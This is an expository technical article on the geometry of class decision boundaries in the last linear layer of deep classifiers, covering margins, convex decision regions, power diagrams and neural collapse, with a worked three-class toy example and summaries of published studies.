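# Class decision boundaries in the feature spaces of deep classifiers

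## What the last layer computes and where its class boundaries lie

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog and truck. A deep classifier does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple numerical operations called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. Training starts with random values for the numbers inside the layers and adjusts them over many labelled examples until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. The trained network often works well but is hard to interpret, because it computes each answer in a very large number of small steps.

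Most deep classifiers end in a linear layer, which only computes weighted sums, so ordinary geometry describes it exactly. From the layer's weights and biases, one can calculate where in feature space the network's answer switches from cat to dog, and how far a particular photograph's features lie from that boundary.

### From an input to a decision

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) split the network just before its last layer in *Rethinking Classifier and Adversarial Attack* to separate a nonlinear problem from a linear one. Everything before the split is the feature extractor. It turns an input x into a feature vector h, a list of d numbers also called the representation of x. The feature space is the space of all such lists. When d = 3, it is ordinary three-dimensional space and h is a point in it. Real networks have many more dimensions. Several of the image, speech and text models that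 Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) examined in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* use 768. The formulas are the same in any number of dimensions.

Everything after the cut is the head. For each of the K classes it stores a class weight vector w_k, which is another list of d numbers, and a single number b_k, the bias. The score of class k, its logit, is

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

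where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The network's decision is the class with the highest logit.

A toy head with three features and three classes illustrates nearly everything that follows. Its biases are zero and its class weight vectors are cat = (2, 1, 0), dog = (1, 2, 0) and truck = (−2, −2, 0). Suppose the extractor maps a photograph to h = (3, 1, 4). The cat logit is 2·3 + 1·1 + 0·4 = 7, the dog logit is 5 and the truck logit is −8, so the decision is cat.

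Logits can be any size and can be negative, so they are not probabilities. The usual conversion is the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The outputs are positive and add up to one. In the example, exp(7) is about 1,097, exp(5) about 148 and exp(−8) about 0.0003, which gives cat a probability of about 0.88, dog 0.12 and truck less than one in a million. A larger logit always gives a larger probability, so softmax does not change the order of the classes, and the logits alone determine the decision and its boundaries.

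### The boundary between two classes

The margin between two classes is the difference between their logits. In the example, cat leads dog by 2 and truck by 15. The margin determines the odds between the two classes, because dividing one softmax probability by the other cancels the shared denominator and leaves exp(z_i − z_j). A margin of 2 therefore means odds of about 7 to 1 for cat over dog, whatever the other logits are.

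The two classes tie when the margin is zero. Writing out both logits and collecting terms gives the pairwise boundary,

(w_i − w_j) · h + (b_i − b_j) = 0

This equation describes a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane (the flat equivalent) if there are more. For cat and dog, the difference of the weights is (1, −1, 0), so the two classes tie when h_1 = h_2. The photograph has h_1 = 3 and h_2 = 1, so it is on the cat side.

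The vector w_i − w_j is the boundary normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Subtracting the boundary equations for any two points on the boundary cancels the biases and shows that w_i − w_j has a dot product of zero with the step between those points. Changing b_i − b_j shifts the boundary along its normal without tilting it. If the dog class had a bias of 2 instead of 0, the cat–dog boundary would pass through the photograph's feature vector, and both logits would be 7.

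The distance from h to the boundary takes one more step. Moving h by some vector v changes the margin by (w_i − w_j) · v. For a step of fixed length this change is largest when v points straight along the normal, and then each unit of distance changes the margin by |w_i − w_j|, the length of the normal. To bring the margin to zero along this shortest route one must therefore travel

distance = |z_i − z_j| / |w_i − w_j|

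That route ends at the boundary point, which is the projection of h onto the boundary. For cat and dog, this point is (2, 2, 4). Yang and colleagues use the same formula without the absolute value, which gives a signed distance, positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other.

| Pair | Boundary normal | Length of normal | Margin at h | Distance from h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
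| cat–dog | (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| cat–truck | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| dog–truck | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 13 | 2.6 |

Distance from a boundary is different from margin, and the two need not be proportional across boundaries. The photograph is only about twice as far from the cat–truck boundary as from the cat–dog boundary, but the odds are 7 to 1 for cat over dog and more than 3 million to 1 for cat over truck. The cat–truck normal is longer, so the margin grows faster with distance from that boundary.

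The disagreement can even reverse the order of the competing classes. A different feature vector, (10, −7, 4), has logits of 13 for cat, −4 for dog and −6 for truck, so dog is in second place. But the cat–dog boundary is 12 units away and the cat–truck boundary only 3.8, so the smallest change to this vector that alters the decision changes it to truck. An account of the decision that names the closest class should therefore specify whether closeness is measured by logit or by distance to the boundary.

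### Only differences between weights matter

A logit depends on the weight vector of its own class, but the margin, the boundary, the distance and the softmax probabilities depend on the class weight vectors only through their differences. Adding the same vector u to all K class weight vectors raises every logit by u · h. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax formula by exp(u · h), which cancels, so no probability changes for any input. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (Beggas, 2026) treats this freedom as a redundancy and removes it by centring, which subtracts from each logit the average over all classes. Subtracting the average weight vector from each row of the head, and the average bias from each bias, has the same effect.

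Because of this redundancy, a large weight in a trained head's w_k means little until one compares it with the same entry for the other classes. Adding u = (0, 0, 5) to the three vectors of the example changes cat to (2, 1, 5) and the logits to 27, 25 and 12, but leaves the probabilities exactly as they were. The third feature raises the scores of dog and truck just as much as that of cat, so it is no evidence for cat, although someone who looked only at the cat vector would conclude that it was the strongest.

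No boundary normal in the example has a component along the third feature, so its value could be 4, 0 or 400 without changing any margin. Beggas calls the set of such directions the invisible subspace of the head. The normals of K classes span at most K − 1 dimensions, so with d features the invisible subspace has at least d − (K − 1) dimensions whenever that number is positive. One of the models of Tětková and colleagues sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics from 768 features, so its invisible subspace has at least 749 dimensions. With the same 768 features and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the normals can span the whole feature space, so there may be no invisible directions.

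### The shape of a decision region

The decision region of class i is the set of feature vectors for which class i has the highest logit. For h to belong to it, class i has to beat each of the other K − 1 classes, and each of those contests is one inequality:

(w_i − w_j) · h + (b_i − b_j) > 0

Each inequality holds in a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the region is the part of feature space that all K − 1 half-spaces share. A head with K classes has K(K − 1)/2 pairwise boundaries. With 1,000 classes there are 499,500 boundaries, and each class is involved in 999 of them.

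Crossing a pairwise boundary does not always change the decision. At (−1, −1, 0) the cat and dog logits tie at −3, but the truck logit is 4, so crossing the cat–dog boundary there swaps second and third place and the decision stays truck. But for the class with the highest logit, the nearest of its K − 1 boundaries always marks a change of decision, because h crosses none of the others before reaching it and so is still in that class's region. The photograph's distance of 1.41 is therefore also its exact distance to the nearest change of decision in feature space.

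An intersection of half-spaces is always convex: if two points belong to it, so does the whole straight segment between them. Tětková and colleagues give a short proof, following a standard textbook argument. Take two feature vectors that both belong to class i, and any mixture of them, with a share λ of the first and 1 − λ of the second. Because logits are linear, each logit of the mixture is the same mixture of the two original logits. Class i had the higher logit at both ends, so it has the higher logit in between. (Their version leaves out the biases, but since the two shares add up to one, a bias passes through unchanged.)

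The proof of this convexity uses nothing about training, so a head with random weights has convex regions too, and convexity is not evidence that the network has learned a tidy concept of "cat". The proof also concerns only the classes that the model predicts. The feature vectors of photographs that actually show cats may be scattered over several regions. In earlier layers, where more nonlinear steps follow, convexity has to be measured. Tětková and colleagues did this by drawing pairs of inputs with the same predicted class and placing ten evenly spaced points on the segment between their representations. They then ran those points through the rest of the network and counted how many kept the class. They found approximate convexity in all the domains they tried, from images to medical data.

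Not every point in a region corresponds to an input. Many extractors end with a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the toy network had one, the truck region would still exist in the feature space, but no photograph could be classified as a truck, because the truck logit is positive only when at least one of the first two features is negative. The example therefore has to allow negative features.

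When the biases are zero, each region is also a cone with its tip at the origin, because multiplying h by any positive number multiplies all the logits by that number and keeps their order. In the plane of the first two features, the toy head's regions are wedges of about 98 degrees for cat, 98 for dog and 164 for truck. The predicted class depends only on the direction of h, and for a given direction, a longer vector gives a more confident prediction. Doubling the photograph's feature vector to (6, 2, 8) doubles every margin and raises the cat probability from 0.88 to 0.98, while halving the original vector lowers it to 0.73. With non-zero biases, the regions stay convex but in general are no longer cones around the origin. Zero biases are still a reasonable approximation, since Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, examined the last layers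 of trained networks across several architectures and datasets and found that bias values tend to be small.

Softmax confidence is low near a boundary and can keep rising as h moves away, even into parts of feature space where no training example landed. A vector deep inside the cat region may therefore come from an input unlike any cat. In practice this happens less often than one might fear. When Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three handwritten digits, pictures of clothing reliably got low confidence, partly because unfamiliar inputs tend to produce shorter feature vectors. In a simple low-dimensional task, however, unfamiliar inputs did get high confidence. When confidence failed to flag unfamiliar images on the standard image benchmarks, it was mainly because their features overlapped with those of the training data. The geometry of the last layer cannot separate inputs that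 overlap in this way.

There is a second way to describe all the regions at once, as a map of territories around K centres. In the simplest such map, the Voronoi diagram, every point belongs to its nearest centre. A power diagram gives each centre a head start, a number that one subtracts from the squared distance before comparing. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, show that taking the largest of several linear functions always produces a power diagram, and Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Learning as Cluster-induced Voronoi Diagrams*, apply the idea to classifier heads. The class with the highest logit is the one that minimises

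|h − w_k|² − |w_k|² − 2b_k

Multiplying out the first square turns the expression into |h|² − 2(w_k · h + b_k). Since |h|² is the same for all classes, the class with the largest logit has the smallest value. For the photograph, the values are 12 for cat, 16 for dog and 42 for truck.

Because of the head start |w_k|² + 2b_k, the head does not always pick the class with the nearest weight vector. In the toy head, the head start is 5 for both cat and dog and 8 for truck, so the head classifies the point (−0.1, −0.1, 0) as truck even though it lies closer to the cat and dog vectors. The head always picks the class with the nearest weight vector only when all the head starts are equal, for instance with zero biases and weight vectors of equal length.

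The diagram alone does not show that the centres are prototypes, with w_cat as the ideal cat, because different centres can produce the same regions. Ma and colleagues describe these regions with centres at w_k/2 and correspondingly different head starts, and adding a common vector u to all the weights moves every centre without changing the regions. The classifier fixes the boundaries, but the centres depend partly on how the regions are described. Any claim that the centres resemble typical members of a class needs evidence from the features themselves.

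### The same boundaries among raw inputs

The class boundaries are flat in feature space, and the feature extractor accounts for all their bending in input space. The input boundary between classes i and j is the set of images for which the two logits are equal, and an image lies on it exactly when its feature vector lies on the flat boundary. Balestriero and colleagues show that in ReLU networks the input boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at angles. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that a class's region in these networks is a union of many flat-sided pieces. Such a union need not be convex or even connected. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature around small colour photographs and found that at every boundary point they examined, the boundary curves towards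 the image in some directions and away from it in others. A distance of 1.41 in feature space therefore does not directly measure how many pixels one would have to change.

### What a position could explain

For the example photograph, h lies on the cat side of both relevant boundaries, 1.41 from the dog boundary and 3 from the truck boundary. These distances come from the same numbers as the logits, so they add no information about the scores. Multiplying each distance by the length of its normal gives the margin, and softmax gives the probabilities from the margins. The geometry does add a direction, since the normal (1, −1, 0) gives the one combination of features that separates cat from dog for this head. A researcher can try to find out what that combination responds to, or change it and watch the output. The geometry doesn't show what the first two features stand for or why the extractor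 produced 3 and 1 for this photograph. This leaves the question of whether h's position relative to the class boundaries explains the decision or only restates it.

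## Measuring how class weights and features line up after training

The head alone determines the boundaries, but how much a boundary can explain depends on where the feature vectors lie around it. If the feature vectors of cat photographs are scattered, the distance of one of them from the cat–dog boundary can carry information about that particular photograph, but if they all coincide, the distance is the same for every cat photograph. Training pushes the feature vectors of each class towards coinciding, usually without getting them all the way there, so a practitioner should measure how close they are to this state before interpreting any boundary. The measurement requires only the head's weights and the feature vectors of some labelled inputs.

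### What to measure

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) introduced most of the measurements that follow. Let μ_k be the average feature vector of the training inputs of class k, and μ the average of these K class averages. The difference m_k = μ_k − μ is the centred class average, which locates class k relative to the other classes. The class weight vectors need centring too, as the previous section explained, so here w_k is the weight vector of class k minus the average weight vector over all classes.

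Within-class spread compares the scatter inside the classes with the separation between them:

spread = (mean of |h − μ_y|² over inputs) / (mean of |m_k|² over classes)

Here h is the feature vector of an input and μ_y is the average of the input's class. A spread of 0.02 means that a typical feature vector lies about 14 per cent as far from its class average as the class average lies from μ. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) use this ratio in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) also use it in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*. They chose it because it is stable and takes little computation, and they compute it on only 5 per cent of the training data.

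Two further numbers describe how evenly the class averages are arranged:

length error = (standard deviation of |m_k|) / (mean of |m_k|)

angle error = mean over pairs of classes of |cos(m_i, m_j) + 1/(K − 1)|

The target −1/(K − 1) is the cosine in a perfectly even arrangement; its derivation follows below. Both formulas apply equally to the class weight vectors. To compare the averages with the weights, one scales each set to the same overall size and adds up the squared differences:

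misalignment = sum over classes of |w_k / a − m_k / b|²

where a is the square root of the sum of all |w_k|², and b is the same for the m_k. The result is zero exactly when the weight vectors are one common positive multiple of the centred averages. The last measurement is the share of inputs for which the class with the highest logit differs from the class with the nearest average.

For example, suppose the toy head from the previous section, with cat = (2, 1, 0), dog = (1, 2, 0) and truck = (−2, −2, 0), has a training set of six photographs. The two cat photographs have feature vectors (3, 1, 4) and (3, 1, 0), the two dog photographs (1, 3, 4) and (1, 3, 0), and the two truck photographs (−4, −4, 4) and (−4, −4, 0). The centred averages are (3, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (−4, −4, 0).

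| Measurement | Toy network | Full collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within-class spread | 0.23 | 0 |
| Length error of the class averages | 0.29 | 0 |
| Angle error of the class averages | 0.63 | 0 |
| Misalignment of weights and averages | 0.0015 | 0 |
| Disagreement with the nearest average | 0 of 6 | 0 |

The weights line up almost perfectly with the class averages, but the averages are far from evenly arranged. The cat and dog averages have a cosine of 0.6 with each other and −0.89 with the truck average, whereas an even arrangement of three classes would give −0.5 for every pair. A good value on one measure therefore doesn't guarantee good values on the others. The head and the nearest-average rule can also agree on the training photographs but differ elsewhere. At (−1, −0.5, 2), the head classifies the point as truck, but the nearest average is the dog average.

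The measured spread also depends on the formula. Papyan and colleagues use Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/K, where Σ_W is the covariance matrix of the deviations h − μ_y, Σ_B is the covariance matrix of the class averages, ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse (an inverse that ignores directions without variation) and Tr adds up the diagonal. This formula divides the spread in each direction by the separation of the classes in that direction and drops directions in which the class averages don't differ. In the toy network it gives zero, because the photographs of each class differ only in the third feature, which belongs to the head's invisible subspace. The simple ratio gives 0.23 for the same data because, as *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) points out, it disregards the structure of the covariance matrix.

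For a single boundary, the most relevant figure is the spread along the line between the two class averages. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, define it as

directional spread = (variance of class i along the line from μ_i to μ_j) / |μ_i − μ_j|²

If weights and class averages are aligned, the line between two class averages is parallel to the boundary normal, so only variation along that line changes the margin. Luthra and colleagues measured both the total spread and the spread along this line in networks trained without labels. The directional spread fell strongly during training, even where the total spread remained large. A practitioner who reports only the total could conclude that such a network is disorderly, even though it is orderly with respect to its class boundaries.

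### Neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues found that all these errors shrink together late in training, and named this process neural collapse. It has four properties. The feature vectors of each class gather at their average (NC1). The centred averages approach equal lengths, and the angles between them approach the largest value that all pairs can share (NC2). The class weight vectors become proportional to the centred averages (NC3), and the head comes to choose the class whose average is nearest to the feature vector (NC4).

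Papyan and colleagues trained 480 image classifiers from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet, with the same number of training images in every class. They minimised the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This loss keeps falling as margins grow, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. They therefore trained for 300 to 350 epochs (passes through the training data), well beyond the point at which training accuracy reached 99.9 per cent, or 99.6 per cent on ImageNet. They call this period the terminal phase of training.

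They plot the decline of the errors and set no threshold at which collapse counts as complete. Between the first epoch with essentially no training errors and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of dataset and network, and the median change across all 21 was 0.35 percentage points. Accuracy fell in the other three, with the largest drop for DenseNet on ImageNet, from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent. So the geometry changes a good deal while the decisions on new images change little.

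The set-up favoured collapse. The classes were balanced, and Papyan and colleagues used no data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes), so the training images did not vary from epoch to epoch. When classes differ in size, the class averages settle into other, uneven arrangements.

### The simplex frame

The arrangement in NC2 is a simplex frame: K vectors of equal length with equal, largest possible angles between them. The cosine follows from one line of algebra, which Pearce and colleagues also give. The centred averages sum to zero. If they all have length r and every pair has cosine c, then squaring their sum gives

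0 = K r² + K(K − 1) r² c

so c = −1/(K − 1). No arrangement with equal angles can do better, because a smaller c would make the square of a sum negative.

For three classes, one simplex frame consists of (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41) and (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82). Each vector has length 1 and each pair has a dot product of −0.5, so all three lie in one plane at 120 degrees to each other. A simplex frame for K classes spans K − 1 dimensions, and rotating or rescaling it produces another simplex frame.

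When the head aligns with the frame and its boundaries run midway between the averages, each class average is the same distance from all K − 1 of its boundaries. That distance is r √(K / (2(K − 1))), half the distance between two class averages.

| Classes | Cosine | Angle | Distance from average to boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° | 0.87 r |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° | 0.75 r |
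| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.06° | 0.71 r |

With 1,000 classes, the angle error is a weak test because the target angle is almost a right angle. Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically about 0.02 in magnitude, so a head with random weights would already have a small angle error. For large K, the measured error means little unless it is compared with the error for an untrained head of the same size.

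Papyan and colleagues also show why this arrangement is a good one. They consider a designer who can place K class averages of limited length anywhere and choose any linear head, knowing that a little random noise will disturb each feature vector. As the noise shrinks, the error rate falls fastest if and only if the averages form a simplex frame. Papyan and colleagues leave open how training finds this ideal design.

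### Why the head aligns with the averages

A large part of the answer for the head (though not for the features) lies in its tendency to maximise the gaps between classes. Li, Ding and Gao (2018), in *On the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, start from a theorem by Soudry and colleagues about linear classifiers on fixed data and apply it to the last layer of a deep network. After t steps of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the weight vectors have the form

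w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t + ρ_k(t)

where the remainder ρ_k stays bounded. The first term grows without limit, so it eventually determines the direction. The vectors ŵ_k solve the following problem:

minimise |w_1|² + … + |w_K|², subject to (w_y − w_j) · h ≥ 1 for every training input and every wrong class j

This is a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the boundaries and the nearest training points. A point's distance to the boundary between classes i and j is its margin divided by |w_i − w_j|, so keeping all margins at 1 or more with the shortest possible weights makes the distances large.

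The drift is slow. Between a thousand and a million steps, log t only doubles, so the relative weight of the remainder roughly halves. The theorem also requires the training loss to go to zero, which rules out a permanent penalty on large weights. It assumes fixed features, but the features in a deep network keep changing during training. Li and colleagues argue informally that the features change little late in training.

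Their experiments partly support this. They switched off all such penalties, gave the networks a two-dimensional last feature space so they could draw it, and compared the head's boundary with that of a support vector machine trained on the same features. The two boundaries were nearly parallel for pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With all ten classes of Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), some of the boundaries still differed clearly from the support vector machine's after 1,000 epochs. However, ten classes are hard to separate in two dimensions, since an evenly spaced simplex frame for them would need nine dimensions.

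Papyan and colleagues worked out what the maximum-margin head must be if the features have already collapsed onto a simplex frame. All inputs of class i now share one feature vector, which is m_i when measured from μ. The many constraints of the support vector machine reduce to one for each ordered pair of classes:

(w_i − w_j) · m_i ≥ 1

Adding up all K(K − 1) of these, and using the fact that the m_i sum to zero, leaves a single weaker condition:

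w_1 · m_1 + … + w_K · m_K ≥ K − 1

The shortest weights that satisfy this condition are the averages scaled by a common factor, w_k = α m_k, because any other component would add length without raising the sum. With these weights, the margin of class i over class j at m_i is α(|m_i|² − m_i · m_j). In a simplex frame this margin is the same for all pairs, and the smallest α that meets the summed condition makes it exactly 1. The aligned head therefore satisfies the original constraints and solves the original problem too.

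The nearest-average rule then follows, as in the Voronoi diagram of the previous section. When the m_k have equal length and the biases compensate for μ, the class with the largest logit is the one whose average is nearest to the feature vector.

The check of the original constraints relies on the class averages having equal lengths and equal angles between them. If they don't, the weights of a maximum-margin head can point somewhat away from the averages, so practitioners have to measure alignment instead of assuming it. The argument also assumes that the features have already collapsed, so it cannot explain why they collapse.

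### Why the features collapse

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, address that question with a much simpler model. They remove the extractor and treat each training input's feature vector as a free variable, which training can place anywhere. They argue that this is justified because modern networks have enough parameters to produce almost any features for their training data. The objective is the cross-entropy loss plus weight decay, a penalty on squared size, applied here to the features as well as to the head. They assume that the classes are balanced and that the feature space has at least as many dimensions as there are classes.

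In this model, the spread within a class disappears because replacing differing features with their class average always improves the objective. For a fixed head, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the feature vector, so the loss at the average of several feature vectors from the class is never higher than the average of their losses. The penalty is also lower when all the feature vectors equal their average than when they are scattered around it.

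Zhu and colleagues prove that the only global minima are fully collapsed simplex frames with an aligned head, and that every other point where the gradient vanishes has a direction in which the objective curves downwards. There are therefore no poor local minima, and any training method that can leave those other points ends in collapse. In an experiment, they fixed the head of a ResNet18 as a simplex frame before training and reduced the feature dimension to the number of classes. This cut memory use by over 20 per cent with no loss in accuracy on new images.

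Because the model does not include the input images, it predicts the same collapse whether the labels are correct or random, as long as the feature extractor can fit them. Collapse on the training data is therefore not evidence that the network has learned what images of the same class, such as cats, have in common.

Researchers disputed whether free features are a fair stand-in for real ones until Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) connected the two in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. Residual networks and transformers add a small correction to their features at each block instead of computing them afresh. Suppose a network must multiply a number by e^a over L blocks. Each block can multiply it by about 1 + a/L, using a weight of a/L. The total penalty is L · (a/L)² = a²/L, which approaches zero as the network gets deeper. A very deep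 residual network can therefore move its features almost anywhere with almost no penalty, so they behave like free variables.

Súkeník and colleagues prove from this that, in deep enough networks, every global optimum is close to full collapse. The remaining distance shrinks roughly as 1/√L, so quadrupling the depth L about halves it. The theorem assumes that classes are balanced and that identical inputs have identical labels. The second assumption excludes language model pretraining, where the same text can continue in many ways. In this form, the theorem also covers only networks with one linear layer per block. With two, as in the usual transformer, the result requires the penalty on all layers but the last to weaken as depth grows, and Súkeník and colleagues construct a dataset on which collapse cannot otherwise be reached.

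A theorem about optimal solutions does not show whether training reaches them. The same three researchers trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 epochs on two image datasets and a collection of film reviews. The collapse errors fell as depth increased, as the theory predicts.

### How far ordinary training gets

The weight vectors of trained classifiers come fairly close to the ideal arrangement. Pearce and colleagues measured them in several architectures and found that their lengths were similar across classes and the cosines between them clustered around −1/(K − 1). With many classes, the distribution had a tail of positive cosines from related classes, such as different breeds of dog. Most training features pointed in nearly the same direction as the weight vector of their class, but the features of each class had not shrunk to a single point.

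Accuracy hardly depends on this arrangement, so a practitioner can't infer the geometry from good accuracy. When Pearce and colleagues froze the head of a small network in various lopsided positions and trained the rest on three digits, every version reached a test accuracy of about 99.5 per cent, but the versions differed greatly in how well their confidence separated digits from pictures of clothing.

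The features lag behind the classifier head in approaching neural collapse. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet18 networks with ordinary cross-entropy and measured the effective rank of the features, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which they spread. With K classes, a simplex frame of class averages has an effective rank of K − 1. They also measured the average squared distance between a feature vector and the weight vector of its class.

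| Measurement | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Full collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective rank of the class averages | 8.6 | 57.1 | 9 and 99 |
| Effective rank of the weight vectors | 8.9 | 89.7 | 9 and 99 |
| Effective rank within a class | 22.5 | 96.4 | 0 |
| Squared distance, features to weights | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0 |

With ten classes, the class averages and weights were almost evenly arranged. With a hundred, the averages covered little more than half the available dimensions, although the weights covered most of them. Effective rank measures how many directions the features spread in, not how far they spread, so the within-class value of 22.5 could reflect either a tiny spread or a large one. The distance between features and weights is clearer evidence that alignment was incomplete.

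Koromilas and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the cross-entropy loss, which allows features to grow while the weights shrink. This leaves every logit unchanged and lowers a penalty that applies only to weights, so training can lower the objective without improving any angle. When they fixed the lengths of features and weights and used their own loss functions, the class averages reached the ideal ranks of 9.0 and 99.0. Test accuracy went from 94.6 to at most 94.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1 to at most 73.6 per cent on CIFAR-100.

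Transformers show a similar pattern in the one direct measurement from 2026, reported in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*. The model was a small vision transformer trained on MNIST, first with cross-entropy and then with squared error. Its within-class spread fell below 0.05 after 400 to 420 epochs, levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021, and did not reach 0.01 within 800 epochs. MNIST is about the easiest of the standard image datasets, so an ordinary run on harder data should produce no tighter collapse than this.

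These results are more consistent with those of Papyan and colleagues than the verdicts suggest. The 2020 curves show errors approaching zero under long training on fixed images, while the later figures show what remains at the end of particular runs. Whether a network "has collapsed" depends on the threshold chosen, and the review *Neural Collapse* (2022) calls for better metrics or thresholds for this reason. Until these exist, reporting the measured spread is more useful than stating that a network has collapsed.

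### What collapse does to the explanation of a single input

Under full collapse, all training inputs of a class share one feature vector, so they also share everything computed from it, including the logits, the margins, the boundary points and the distances to the boundaries. A dark photograph of a sleeping cat and a bright one of a leaping cat would have the same projection onto the cat–dog boundary. That projection describes how the network separates cats from dogs in general, but it gives no information about either photograph beyond the predicted class, which was already known.

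If collapse were complete, the losing classes would all tie for second place, because in a simplex frame each class average is equally far from all its boundaries and all the losing logits are equal. Papyan and colleagues count better interpretability among the benefits of collapse. This is fair for the classifier as a whole, since one short description covers all its regions, but collapse makes individual decisions harder to interpret.

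Hui and colleagues consider a network trained to tell apart only two broad classes, each containing five kinds of image. If the network collapses fully on new images too, its features take just two values, and no classifier using them can identify the ten original kinds with more than 20 per cent accuracy. In a milder version of this experiment, they took networks at different stages of training on two broad classes and retrained them on the finer classes. Networks that had collapsed more did worse on the finer classes.

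Collapse is mostly confined to the training data, which helps anyone who wants to explain individual decisions. Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero, and measured the spread on training and test images separately. The training spread often became negligible, though it remained visible in some networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10. The test spread was much larger and did not become negligible in any setting.

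We should not expect test images to collapse onto the averages of their correct classes regardless of training set size, because a network trained on ten images would then classify new images as well as any classifier could. Hui and colleagues also tested a weaker condition, under which each test image may land on any one of K points, including a wrong one, and it failed too. When they enlarged a CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test features clustered more tightly but the training features clustered less tightly. Spread measured on training data is therefore a poor guide to the spread of new inputs, which most need explaining.

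Some of the remaining spread does not help explain a decision. Suppose the toy network receives two new cat photographs, with feature vectors (3, 1, 9) and (2, 1.5, 2). The first is far from the cat average of (3, 1, 2), but only in the third feature, so its margin over dog is 2, the same as the average's. The second is much closer to the average, but its margin is only 0.5. A projection onto the cat–dog boundary captures what is unusual about the second photograph but not the first.

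The directional spread on held-out inputs measures the amount of this useful variation. If it is 0.01, the standard deviation along the line between two class averages is a tenth of the gap between them, and a boundary halfway along is five standard deviations from either average. Most inputs then have nearly the same margin. The exceptions are inputs far from their class average in the direction of another class, including those the network misclassifies.

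Feature vectors retain more individual detail when they come from earlier layers or from networks that see each training example at most once, as is common with very large datasets. Hui and colleagues note that such networks do not collapse on their training data, because they are never trained to fit it exactly. They also trained a small network with three hidden layers on 1,000 digits, and found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, while the first collapsed least. However, the head's flat boundaries exist only in the last feature space.

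## When classes are many, unequal or related

In a simplex frame, all classes are equally far apart, so the weight vectors for cat and dog are no closer together than those for cat and truck. The frame requires enough feature dimensions, and the theory that predicts it assumes classes of equal size and does not account for what the inputs look like. Many classifiers violate at least one of these conditions, and language models violate all of them. The angles between their weight vectors are unequal. Some of the differences carry information about the classes, while others come only from having too many classes for the available dimensions or from scarce data.

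### More classes than dimensions

The K vectors of a simplex frame sum to zero, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions. They cannot span fewer. Suppose the vectors have length 1 and some weighted sum a_1 w_1 + … + a_K w_K is zero. Taking the dot product with w_j gives

a_j − (sum of the other a's) / (K − 1) = 0

In any linear relation among the K vectors of a simplex frame, each coefficient equals the average of the others, so all the coefficients are equal. The only such relation, up to scaling, is that the vectors sum to zero, so they span exactly K − 1 dimensions. Four classes, for example, need three dimensions. In a plane, the angles between neighboring vectors add up to 360 degrees, so with four vectors at least one angle is 90 degrees or less, but a simplex frame of four vectors needs 109.5 degrees between every pair.

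Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, describe the arrangement that takes over when the classes outnumber the dimensions. A softmax code is a set of K weight vectors of length 1 that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

separation = the smallest distance, over all classes k, from w_k to the convex hull of the other weight vectors

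The convex hull of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted averages. For four classes in a plane, the softmax code is the cross (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), which has a separation of 1. If the two lines of the cross met at 60 degrees instead of 90, the separation would be 0.87.

With K classes and d feature dimensions, the softmax code is the simplex frame when K is at most d + 1. With two dimensions it is a regular polygon. When K is between d + 2 and 2d, the best separation is exactly 1. The weight vectors can achieve this by pointing along the positive and negative coordinate axes, so that any two are perpendicular or opposite. A simplex frame has a separation of K/(K − 1), which is 1.001 for 1,000 classes, so representing the 1,000 classes of ImageNet in 768 dimensions lowers the best separation by only 0.1 per cent. For larger K, Jiang and colleagues show that the number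 of dimensions needed for a given separation grows roughly with the logarithm of K. This helps to explain how face recognition systems can distinguish millions of people with 512 features.

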